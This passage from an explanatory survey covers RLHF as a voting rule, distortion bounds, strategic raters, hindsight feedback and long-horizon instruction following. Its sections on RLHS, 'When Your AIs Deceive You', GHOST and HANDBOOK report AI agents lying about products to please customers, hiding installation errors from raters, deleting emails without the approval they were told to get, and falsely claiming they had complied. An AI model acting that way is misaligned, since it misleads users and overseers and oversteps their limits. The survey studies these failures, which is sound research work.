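| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both other answers, but B has the highest Borda count and therefore gets the highest reward. Nobody prefers C to B, yet adding C changed the winner from A to B. If everyone had liked the third answer less than A, A would still have won. The learned ranking depends partly on which other answers the developers include in the comparisons.

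Near-duplicates can distort the result further if raters choose from more than two answers. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) considers sets of one short answer from GPT-3.5 and three more informative ones from GPT-4. If 70% of raters prefer the informative style and split evenly among those three answers, each gets about 23% of the choices and the short one gets 30%. The standard model then gives the short answer the highest reward. Xu and colleagues note that the usual format of comparing two answers at a time largely avoids this problem.

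Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Borda counts and average values give the same order if people's disagreements about each answer are independent and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution. The condition fails in the Pell Grant example because a minority has unusually strong feelings about one kind of answer. If people always choose what they value more, no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons. The researchers also see a possible advantage in giving extreme values less weight, since serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

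One remedy is to learn a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single number. A test of this method used data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When users tried to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, and the model was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The method can detect a disagreement and respond cautiously, which is only one way to settle it.

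### How much value can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by dividing the highest average value that any permitted policy could achieve by the average value that a training method achieves. The method's *distortion* is this ratio for the population where it is largest. In the opening example, a method that picks A when it could have picked B has a ratio of 2.0 / 0.6 = 3.3.

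They assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone is Boltzmann-rational with the same $\beta$. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta) = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers, however many people take part. If a person would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D(\beta)$ is 2.34.

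The proof uses a population whose comparisons don't reveal which answer is best on average. Suppose 2.3% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The first group nearly always chooses the special answer, and everyone else chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. With $\beta = 4.6$, every pair of answers splits about 50–50. A training method can therefore do no better than chance at picking the special answer, although that answer is worth 0.023 on average and each of the others 0.0098.

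The next table gives the bounds for large $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows, $o(1)$ shrinks to zero, $O(\beta^2)$ grows at most in proportion to $\beta^2$, and $e^{\Omega(\beta)}$ grows at least exponentially. The last column covers training that must stay close to the starting model, as RLHF normally does.

| Method | Free to choose any answer | Close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between $(1 - o(1))\,\beta$ and $O(\beta^2)$ | At least $e^{\Omega(\beta)}$ |
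| Nash learning | $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ | $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ | At least $(\tfrac{1}{2} + o(1))\,\beta$ |

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in more than half of comparisons, the same aim that Lang and colleagues had for whole conversations. Its distortion is exactly $D(\beta)$, the best possible. The policy at least ties with every permitted rival, including the one with the highest average value, and if two policies tie, their average values differ by at most a factor of $D(\beta)$.

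RLHF can do much worse because it compresses all the comparisons into one score per answer. Suppose a model can give a full answer in English, a short one in English or one in Spanish. Most users (96%) value these at 1, 0.22 and 0, while the other 4% read only Spanish and value them at 0, 0 and 1. Nearly all the training comparisons involve the full answer. With $\beta = 4.6$, the Spanish answer beats the full one 4.9% of the time and the short one does so 4.6% of the time, so the Spanish answer gets a higher reward than the short one. If the starting model almost never writes full answers and training keeps it close to its starting behavior, RLHF teaches it to answer in Spanish. The Spanish answer is worth 0.04 on average, compared with 0.21 for the short English answer, which beats the Spanish one 70% of the time. Nash learning compares the two directly and picks the short answer.

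If the developers don't draw the two answers in a pair independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. But these are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the comparison pairs come from the starting model. They also note that a high average is not enough for fairness.

A chatbot that has information about its users can avoid part of the problem by giving them different answers. In the opening example, giving A to the first group and B to the second raises the average to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound $D(\beta)$ to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. It compares each group's result with the best fixed mix of answers for that group. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of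 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. If what the system can see about users is unrelated to their preferences, the old bound still applies. Separate answers also can't help when people have to share one outcome, such as three housemates sharing one dinner.

### When people have a reason to mislead

So far, everyone has answered honestly. But the first group in the Borda table would do better by pretending to like B least. If its members rank the answers A, C, B, then B's Borda count falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

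A *multi-principal assistance game* extends the assistance game to several principals, the people on whose behalf the assistant acts. The assistant tries to maximise some combination of their rewards, such as the sum, but each person cares only about her own. She may therefore gain by misleading it. In a version that Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, analysed, people first demonstrate what they like and then a robot acts on what it has inferred. The payoff to person $h$ is

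$$U_h = \alpha_h\, V_h(\text{demonstration}) + (1 - \alpha_h)\, V_h(\text{robot's behaviour})$$

where $V_h$ is the value to her and $\alpha_h$ is the weight of the demonstration. The weight rises with the number of demonstrations she gives and falls with the length of time the robot works afterwards.

When $\alpha_h$ is very small, a demonstration is practically a vote, and Gibbard's theorem from voting theory applies. A procedure is *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Under the theorem, a procedure that involves no chance is straightforward only if it has just two possible outcomes or one person decides the result. Nobody gains by supporting the outcome she likes less when there are only two, but when there are more, someone may do better by backing her second choice to prevent her third.

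Suppose three housemates cook for a while, and then a robot takes over. It always cooks the most popular dish and breaks ties at random each evening. Ann values curry at 0.5, pasta at 0.4 and soup at 0.1. Ben cooks pasta and Cal cooks soup. If Ann honestly cooks curry, there is a three-way tie, and the robot's dinners are worth 0.33 to her on average. If she cooks pasta, pasta wins and the robot's dinners are worth 0.4, but she gives up curry on her own turns. Her average is $0.5\alpha + 0.33(1 - \alpha)$ if she cooks curry and 0.4 if she cooks pasta. Honesty is therefore better only if $\alpha$ is above 0.4, which means she cooks more than two dinners for every three that the robot cooks.

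In a second paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give a condition that makes honesty the best strategy under any procedure and whatever the others do. Let $b$ be the weight of a person's own demonstration relative to the robot's behaviour, $M$ the largest reward anyone can get, and $\gamma$ the smallest gap between anyone's best option and the next best. Then it is enough that

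$$b > \frac{M}{\gamma}$$

because misleading the robot costs at least $b\gamma$ and can gain at most $M$. If Ann has the highest value and the narrowest gap in the house, $b$ has to exceed 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, or five dinners of her own for each one from the robot. Smaller stakes also help. With three voters, three options and the most popular option winning, a third of possible preferences give someone a reason to vote strategically when demonstrations cost nothing. The share falls to a ninth when $b = 1$.

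People buy assistants to save themselves work, so they will rarely want to earn most of the reward themselves. In a simulated grid world, the strategic person in the second paper had a reason to be honest only when $b$ was above about 100. A paid rater is even further from earning most of the reward herself, since the answers she picks don't affect her, while the model she helps train may answer millions of other people.

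The condition is more plausible when a system learns from what people do for their own reasons, such as the groceries they buy. The second paper discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. The researchers suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such posts have consequences for the people who write them. But people also write at work with their employer in mind, so these consequences can make them dishonest in a different way.

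Even honest demonstrations may not reveal the best compromise. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total value, 0.8 compared with 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person chooses it. The first paper proves that if people always pick their favourite, a robot that watches them and then commits to one option can have regret that grows in proportion to time. With one such person, its regret would be zero. The paper's remedy is to give people the reward for an option only the first time they choose it, so that they move on to their next favourite. Ignoring constants, the best possible total is then at most $\sqrt{M \log M}$ times the robot's, where $M$ now stands for the number of options.

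### Strategic raters

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They proved that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their construction, the rater disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. With $k$ raters, any method that prevents this by never rewarding dishonesty can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. This follows from Gibbard's theorem, because such a method may have to obey one rater and ignore the other $k - 1$.

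The proposed method is therefore only approximately honest. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and leans towards pessimistic estimates where there is little data. If five raters value humour at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the mean and the median are 3. If the fifth rater claims to value it at 50, the mean rises to 12 but the median stays at 3.

With enough raters and data, the method comes close to the best policy under further assumptions about the raters and the available policies. But a median also ignores genuine strong preferences. In the opening example, 60% of people value B at 1 point less than A and 40% value it at 5 points more, so the median person prefers A, however much B's supporters care. The theorems show what a strategic rater could achieve, but not how many raters act strategically.

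### Several teachers with one set of values

Raters may also disagree because some know more than others, which a bandit can represent. In the *hidden utility bandit* from *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), each arm produces items at random, and the agent sees each item but not its value. The agent can use a turn to ask one of several teachers which of two items is better. Each teacher has a known cost and a known $\beta$, though the paper also shows how to estimate $\beta$.

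In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant papers. Applied papers are worth 8 to her, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, for an average value of 6.6. Another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth only 6 to her, the second conference would be better, with an average of 5.2 compared with 5.0. The system therefore needs to know how much she prefers applied papers, not only that she prefers them.

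A nearly perfect professor's choices can't show the system how much she prefers applied papers to benchmarks, just as a perfectly rational diner's orders couldn't show how much she preferred Thai food to pizza. A less reliable professor's choices can, unless they are too noisy. The noisy professor in the paper, with $\beta = 0.01$, would choose applied papers over benchmarks 50.7% of the time if applied papers were worth 8 and 50.2% of the time if they were worth 6, so the system would need a very large number of answers to tell the two cases apart.

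The method models the problem as a POMDP whose hidden state contains the items' values and what each arm tends to produce. An approximate planner decides when to ask a question and which teacher to ask. On 20 versions of the task, the planner earned more reward than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. Choosing a particular teacher also worked much better than being assigned one at random.

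All the teachers in this model share one utility function. Freedman and colleagues cite well-known RLHF projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, but in their model any such disagreement can only come from differences in reliability. The model can't represent both groups in the opening example, because a teacher whose $\beta$ is zero or more chooses the better item at least half the time. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave conflicts of values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine a group's preferences into one decision.

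### Assistants with several principals

Assistants built for one person already affect others. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such cases, including ones where families or friends share an assistant. Some of the people affected never use the assistant themselves. For example, it may pick up a visitor's voice and treat what she says as an instruction from its owner.

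Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with $N$ principals as choosing

$$\max_{a}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a)$$

from the actions that its rules permit, where $w_i$ is the priority of person $i$. They tested 26 language models on three kinds of task. In one, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of a new model and an engineer tells it to continue. The others involve guarding confidential data and arranging meetings. Models often failed to apply priorities consistently when users disagreed, and they leaked more private information as conversations went on. The chat formats in the test have only one role for users, so everybody's messages reach the model as text from a single user.

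The researchers fixed the priorities and rules in advance, so the test measures whether models follow a given policy for handling conflicts. The models had trouble even though they didn't have to decide whose wishes should count for more.

An assistant may also have to deal with someone other than its principal, the person it represents. For example, it might negotiate with a seller. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this in 75 conversations. Some models resisted the other party's attempts to exploit them and still carried out their principal's legitimate requests. Others protected their principal by refusing broadly, which made them less useful to her.

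### Choosing a rule

Every method of combining preferences determines whose wishes go unmet when they conflict. The table shows what several rules would do in the opening example if people always chose what they valued more.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest average, with points at face value | B |
| Highest average, with everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 | A |
| Majority vote, Nash learning or the median | A |
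| Best average result for the worse-off group | A five times in six, B otherwise |
| A separate answer for each group | A for the first group, B for the second |

Supporters of social choice methods can point out that RLHF already uses a voting rule, the Borda count, which developers adopted by accident. Developers who choose a rule deliberately can look up its known strengths and weaknesses. Nash learning gives a better guarantee than RLHF from the same kind of comparisons, and a rule that protects the worse-off group would give some weight to the students who need the Pell Grant. *Harness-MU* (2026) instead uses a fixed ranking of users by authority. The assistant follows the highest-ranked user and satisfies the others only where their wishes are compatible with hers. This is predictable and suits a company, whose staff already know who can overrule whom.

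One objection to these proposals is that, given Gibbard's theorem, a better rule may only change which lies benefit the people who tell them. A rule with a good worst-case guarantee may also still be a poor rule. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that the classic theory of distortion, in which people choose without noise, favours counting only first choices, a rule that few voting theorists like. Their own theory avoids this result by assuming that everyone's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same $\beta$, which may not be true of real raters. Groupwise methods need someone to list the groups beforehand, and they guarantee nothing to a group left off the list. An authority ranking is of little use when the people involved, such as three housemates, have never agreed on one.

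The theorem also applies to RLHF, so it gives no reason to prefer RLHF's accidental rule to one chosen deliberately. The objection about missing groups is harder to answer, because it also covers people who give no feedback. A visitor whose conversation ends up in someone else's assistant has made no comparisons, so none of the rules in the table would count her preferences.

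## Consequences that arrive later

Simple bandit models leave out mistakes that people notice only later. For example, an assistant that shopped for three housemates could make a mistake on Monday that nobody noticed until Friday, even if the housemates agreed about every dinner.

### A hundred choices or a hundred steps

The difference between independent choices and linked steps matters more as the number of decisions grows. Suppose an assistant makes 100 decisions, gets each one right 99% of the time, and earns 1 point for each right decision. In a bandit, it earns 99 points on average, and each mistake loses 1 point no matter when it happens.

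Now suppose the decisions are linked, so that the assistant earns nothing from its first mistake onward. A mistake on step 2 loses 99 points, while one on step 100 loses only 1. The assistant earns 63 points on average and finishes all 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Few real tasks are this severe, since an assistant can often notice and repair a mistake. Still, the error rate is the same whether or not the decisions are linked, so an assistant's record on independent choices is a poor guide to how it will do on a long task.

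### What a comparison of two paths reveals

Linked steps also make people's comparisons harder to interpret. When researchers train robots or game-playing programs with RLHF, they often show people two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, and ask which is better. Researchers usually assume that people compare the total reward within each segment, known as its *partial return*. They then put these totals into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the rewards for two answers.

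Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a segment starts and ends. They propose that people compare regret, which here measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, then

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\Sigma r(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

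where $\Sigma r(\sigma)$ is the partial return of segment $\sigma$ and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect from state $s$. The segment with lower regret is more likely to win the comparison, again by a logistic function of the difference.

Suppose a delivery van is six streets from its destination and loses 1 point for every street it drives. In one segment, it drives two streets towards the destination, and in another, it drives two streets away from it.

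| Segment | Reward so far | Value of the end state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | −4 | −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0 |
| Away from it | −2 | −8 | −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each segment half the time. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the van that is getting closer. The two models can even favour different segments. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a brick wall with one that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost nothing yet, so it has the higher partial return.

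To see which model fits people better, the researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people who had learned to play a delivery game. The regret model typically gave people's answers a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. The difference is real but modest, and neither model explains most of what people chose. It mattered most with small sets of comparisons, where the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With large sets, both models always led to near-optimal driving.

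The regret model also requires more of people, because they have to recognise good play. It assumes that they judge decisions rather than luck, so they would mark someone down for buying a lottery ticket even if it won. The researchers had taught the participants what every event in the game was worth.

Partial return has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 points to the reward for every street would not change any comparison between segments of equal length. But the van would then gain 1 point per street, so its best plan would be to drive forever without delivering anything. Comparisons based on regret would reveal the difference, because changing the best plan changes which segments fall short of it.

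### A chatbot reward that ignores the future

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to chatbots. A conversation is a sequential task, since each response affects what the user writes next. But the developers of ChatGPT, Llama 2 and other early chatbots learned a reward from comparisons of single responses and trained the model to maximise that reward one response at a time. This treats every turn as a separate bandit problem, which is the same as setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0. The developers couldn't have learned from the comparisons what $\gamma$ should be, because a segment with one step has no later rewards to discount.

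The paper offers another reading of the same procedure. If raters judge responses by regret, the number that the reward model learns is not a reward but an estimate of the *optimal advantage*:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s, a)$ is the total reward from giving response $a$ and then continuing as well as possible, and $V^*(s)$ is the total from giving the best response. Suppose a direct answer leads to a conversation worth 6 points in total, and a clarifying question leads to one worth 9. Their advantages, $Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$, are −3 and 0, so a chatbot that picks the response with the higher advantage asks the question. On this reading, the chatbot can look only one turn ahead without being short-sighted, because the advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

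With $\gamma = 0$, the two readings always give the same policy, since both pick the response with the highest score. The policies can differ if someone treats the scores as rewards and adds them up over several turns. Even then, the policy stays the same for any $\gamma$ if the highest score in every state is 0, because the best total available from any later state is then also 0 and doesn't affect the present choice.

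True advantages meet this condition by definition. Learned ones may not, because comparisons don't determine what constant to add to the scores. A chatbot that added up its scores would gain by prolonging the conversation if the best response scored +1 on every turn, and by ending it quickly if the best response scored −1. Knox and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds. A bias towards or against ending the task strongly predicted when the two uses of the scores would perform differently.

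The success of RLHF doesn't show which reading is right. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that researchers have derived the main RLHF method for language models from both. The advantage reading also depends on raters being able to foresee how a conversation would go. Raters in the delivery game could see the whole map, but someone who rates a chatbot's question has to guess how the user will reply and how well the chatbot will use the answer. Rating whole conversations removes some of this guesswork, but raters still have to guess what happens after the conversation ends.

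### Feedback before the outcome is known

A person who has just received advice often has little except the advice to help her predict how it will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that this gives a chatbot an incentive to make her too optimistic. They contrast two ways of valuing an interaction, which in simplified notation are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b^H}[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}[U(s)]$$

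$U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the user if the world is in state $s$. In the foresight value, $b^H$ is what she believes about the world after talking to the chatbot, so the chatbot can raise this value by changing her beliefs. In the hindsight value, $P^W$ comes from a separate simulation of the world that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying nothing is worth 0 to her, an unsuitable television is worth −1, and the cheapest suitable one would be worth 1. If the chatbot tells the truth, she expects 0. If it falsely recommends a 4K model as 8K, she expects 1, so feedback given at that moment rewards the lie.

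If she instead gives feedback after a simulation has shown her what she bought, the lie earns −1. Even if the simulation wrongly shows 8K resolution one time in five, the lie averages 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, still worse than the truth. The chatbot can't raise that average by describing the television more persuasively. This is why Liang and colleagues can use even an imperfect language model to simulate the outcomes.

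They trained small language models as shopping assistants in this kind of shop, with a larger model playing the customer and simulating the outcomes. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. When the simulated customers gave feedback immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to invent features such as 8K resolution. When the customers saw a simulated outcome before giving feedback, satisfaction and true value rose together.

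The researchers then recruited 200 people, gave each a requirement to shop for, and randomly assigned them to one of the two chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers also decided whether to keep or return their purchase, and the last row of the table comes from those decisions.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
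|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. But on average, users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better to leave the shop without buying anything. A developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

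These were small models from 2023 and 2024. The outcome was also unusually easy to simulate, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulated outcome may not be enough for processes with many stages. A student who takes career advice may not know for years whether it was good, and a simulation of those years would have to predict far more than one feature of a product.

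### Raters who see only part of what happened

Waiting for the outcome helps only if the rater can see it. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of sight, and the user may judge it by a short log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves what can go wrong when RLHF assumes such a rater has seen everything.

In one example, an agent has to install two pieces of software, and the second installation may fail. The agent can attempt it normally, attempt it with a command that hides error messages, or skip it. The rater sees only the log. A successful installation looks the same with or without the command, and an empty log could mean either a hidden failure or a skipped installation.

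Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −6 because the user can't find out what went wrong. Skipping is worth 0. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of being a hidden failure, she values it at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, with errors shown | 1 | 1 |
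| Attempt, with errors hidden | 0 | 2.4 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.2 |

With these numbers, RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors whenever the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure below 2/3. She may know that agents sometimes hide errors and still reward one for doing it.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and a rater who sees nothing suspects that the agent skipped the installation. The agent then learns to print a long log that the rater would rather not read. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that he worked hard and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

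Lang and colleagues call hiding errors *deceptive inflation* and the unwanted log *overjustification*. They prove that whenever RLHF with such a rater prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, the worse policy must show at least one of these faults. The theorem assumes that what the rater sees follows in a fixed way from what happened. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

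If a policy looks better to the rater than the best policy but is actually worse, then she either overestimates it more or underestimates it less than she does the best policy.

An obvious remedy is to model what the rater can see and what she believes about the rest. In simulations of four settings where ordinary RLHF had failed, this produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attributed one of those results to luck. The remedy can fail even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. In the first example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so her choices reveal only the average value of the two cases, weighted by her beliefs. A reward function could add an enormous bonus for success with errors hidden, subtract enough from success with errors shown to keep that average the same, and still fit all her answers.

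In the example with the long log, the comparisons contain enough information to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. But nobody has an exact description of what a real user believes about an agent's unseen work. It may be more practical to give some raters the full record, or to let them question the agent, provided its answers are honest.

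### Preferences about a whole history

So far, every preference has been a sum of rewards for separate steps, even when the rater couldn't see every step. Some preferences, such as those for keeping promises or sharing turns fairly, don't have that form because they depend on what the assistant promised earlier or who has already had a turn.

Suppose an assistant cooks for Ann and Ben on Monday and Tuesday, and each evening it makes the favourite dish of one of them. They don't mind who goes first, but each should get one turn. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action. If the state is just the day of the week, the assistant needs four numbers, such as $R(\text{Mon}, \text{Ann})$ for making Ann's dish on Monday. Whatever those numbers are,

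$$\underbrace{R(\text{Mon},\text{Ann}) + R(\text{Tue},\text{Ben})}_{\text{fair}} + \underbrace{R(\text{Mon},\text{Ben}) + R(\text{Tue},\text{Ann})}_{\text{fair}} = \underbrace{R(\text{Mon},\text{Ann}) + R(\text{Tue},\text{Ann})}_{\text{unfair}} + \underbrace{R(\text{Mon},\text{Ben}) + R(\text{Tue},\text{Ben})}_{\text{unfair}}$$

because the same four numbers appear on both sides. The two fair plans have the same combined total as the two unfair ones, so they can't both be better than both unfair plans.

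*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a task of this shape to prove that Markov rewards can't express every task. The paper considers three ways of saying what an agent should do: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking whole sequences of states and actions. For each, there are environments and tasks that no Markov reward can express. Another such task is for a robot on a grid to move in any direction, as long as it always keeps to the same one.

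A designer who needs only one fair plan can specify it with a Markov reward for making Ann's dish on Monday and Ben's on Tuesday. But this reward sets a timetable, which matches the preference for fairness only while the assistant can follow it. If Ann is away on Monday and the assistant makes Ben's dish, the same reward still favors making Ben's dish again on Tuesday.

Abel and colleagues also tested randomly chosen lists of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could not express some of the lists. People don't choose their preferences at random, so these results don't show how common the problem is in practice. If designers can completely describe a finite environment, they can use an efficient algorithm to find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the 2021 paper gives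 counterexamples but doesn't fully characterize the tasks that Markov rewards cannot express, and it extends the study to tasks with several objectives or an aversion to risk.

The usual reply is that the state was too small. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limits apply to a reward that is Markov with respect to the environment's state space. If Tuesday's state also records whose dish the assistant made on Monday, a reward of 1 for making the other person's dish is enough. This is a special case of Carroll and colleagues' point that an ordinary MDP can represent any way of scoring histories if its state contains the history.

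The drawback is that the state can become very large. Over 30 evenings with two people there are more than a billion possible histories, and a learner that treated each one separately would never see most of them. For fairness, though, the assistant needs only the number of times it has made Ann's dish, which has 31 possible values. *Reward machines* use this kind of summary. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they can express everything that Markov rewards can, as well as rewards that depend on a finite number of features of the history.

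But someone has to know which features matter. For example, a count of Ann's dinners doesn't help if the assistant has promised Ben his favourite dinner for his birthday.

### Old instructions in long tasks

A language model's context is a very large state of this kind, since it can contain everything the user has said, but the model still has to apply an old instruction at the right moment. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to clean up her inbox but get her approval before deleting anything. At first the agent complies. Many unrelated messages later, she asks it to carry on with the inbox, and it starts deleting emails without her approval.

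The researchers built 103 scenarios like this one and ran each in four versions. The history was either short or long, and the new request either repeated the restriction from the history or omitted it. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the restriction.

| | Restriction repeated | Restriction only in the history |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long history | 1.0% | 12.4% |

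Violations became about twelve times as common when the history was long and the restriction was not repeated, though neither condition increased violations on its own. Four other large models broke the restriction in 8.9% to 9.7% of cases when it appeared only in a long history.

Small risks like these add up when an agent works for a long time. If each occasion on which it could break a restriction carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$, however well it has behaved so far, then the chance of at least one violation in $n$ occasions is at least

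$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If an AI has a 1% risk of violating a user's values on each of 100 independent occasions, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. One violation may be enough to cause lasting harm if it deletes emails that the user can't recover.

Agents also struggle with written rules that they receive at the start of a task. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks, each governed by an expert-written company handbook of 20 to 124 pages and requiring about 30 tool calls. For example, an email might ask the agent to dismiss an employee today, when a paragraph in the handbook reserves that decision for someone else. The best of 30 model configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, followed every requirement in 36.2% of trials. Most configurations of leading models did so in less than 25%.

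The best agents' scores are about what unrelated mistakes would produce, so they don't prove that early mistakes spoil everything after them. Each task has about 13 requirements, and allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled these agents' scores. An agent that met each requirement 92.5% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 in 36% of trials and at least 12 in 75%. Other tests provide better evidence of linked failures. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes travel-planning tasks with more than 150 tool calls in which breaking one constraint, such as the budget, can make the whole plan fail.

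Panavas and colleagues found some kinds of failure in many models. Agents lost details of the rules as they worked, and some made a required check and then acted against its result. Some also reported that they had complied when they hadn't, and a rater who sees only the final report would reward that.

Ordinary conversation has a milder version of the problem. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested models in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. Even with only one instruction to follow, models' accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and they did worse as instructions accumulated. In *MultiVerse*, Yang and colleagues found that agents most often broke instructions about the content and format of their replies, when to ask for clarification, and procedure, such as avoiding redundant tool calls.

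Repeating a restriction worked well for GPT-5.5 even after a long history, so an assistant could remind itself of old instructions before it acts, but it would first have to decide which ones still apply. Shen and colleagues assumed that a restriction holds until the user withdraws it, which is sensible for deleting emails. But in the conversations that Li and colleagues simulated, users' preferences changed after life events and the users never said so. An assistant that kept reminding itself of their earlier statements would have served them badly.

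## Scaling the model up: a building assistant in Minecraft

An assistance game includes much of what a bandit leaves out. Actions have consequences, and the assistant keeps learning what the person wants while both work. Until recently, researchers had tried such games only on very small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft, a video game about placing and breaking blocks.

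### The game

The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each location holds one of ten types of block, including air. The player and the assistant can both move around and place or break blocks within reach. There are over 20,000 possible actions, though the rules allow only a few of them at any moment. Only the player can see the house she is supposed to build, and she and the assistant can't talk to each other.

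The figure of $10^{400}$ includes every possible arrangement of blocks, but hardly any look like a house. The goals come from a collection of houses that people built when asked to make any house they liked. These houses tend to have straight walls and level roofs, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest.

The reward depends on the distance $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current building $s$ into the goal $\theta$. Each step earns the amount by which this distance falls:

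$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

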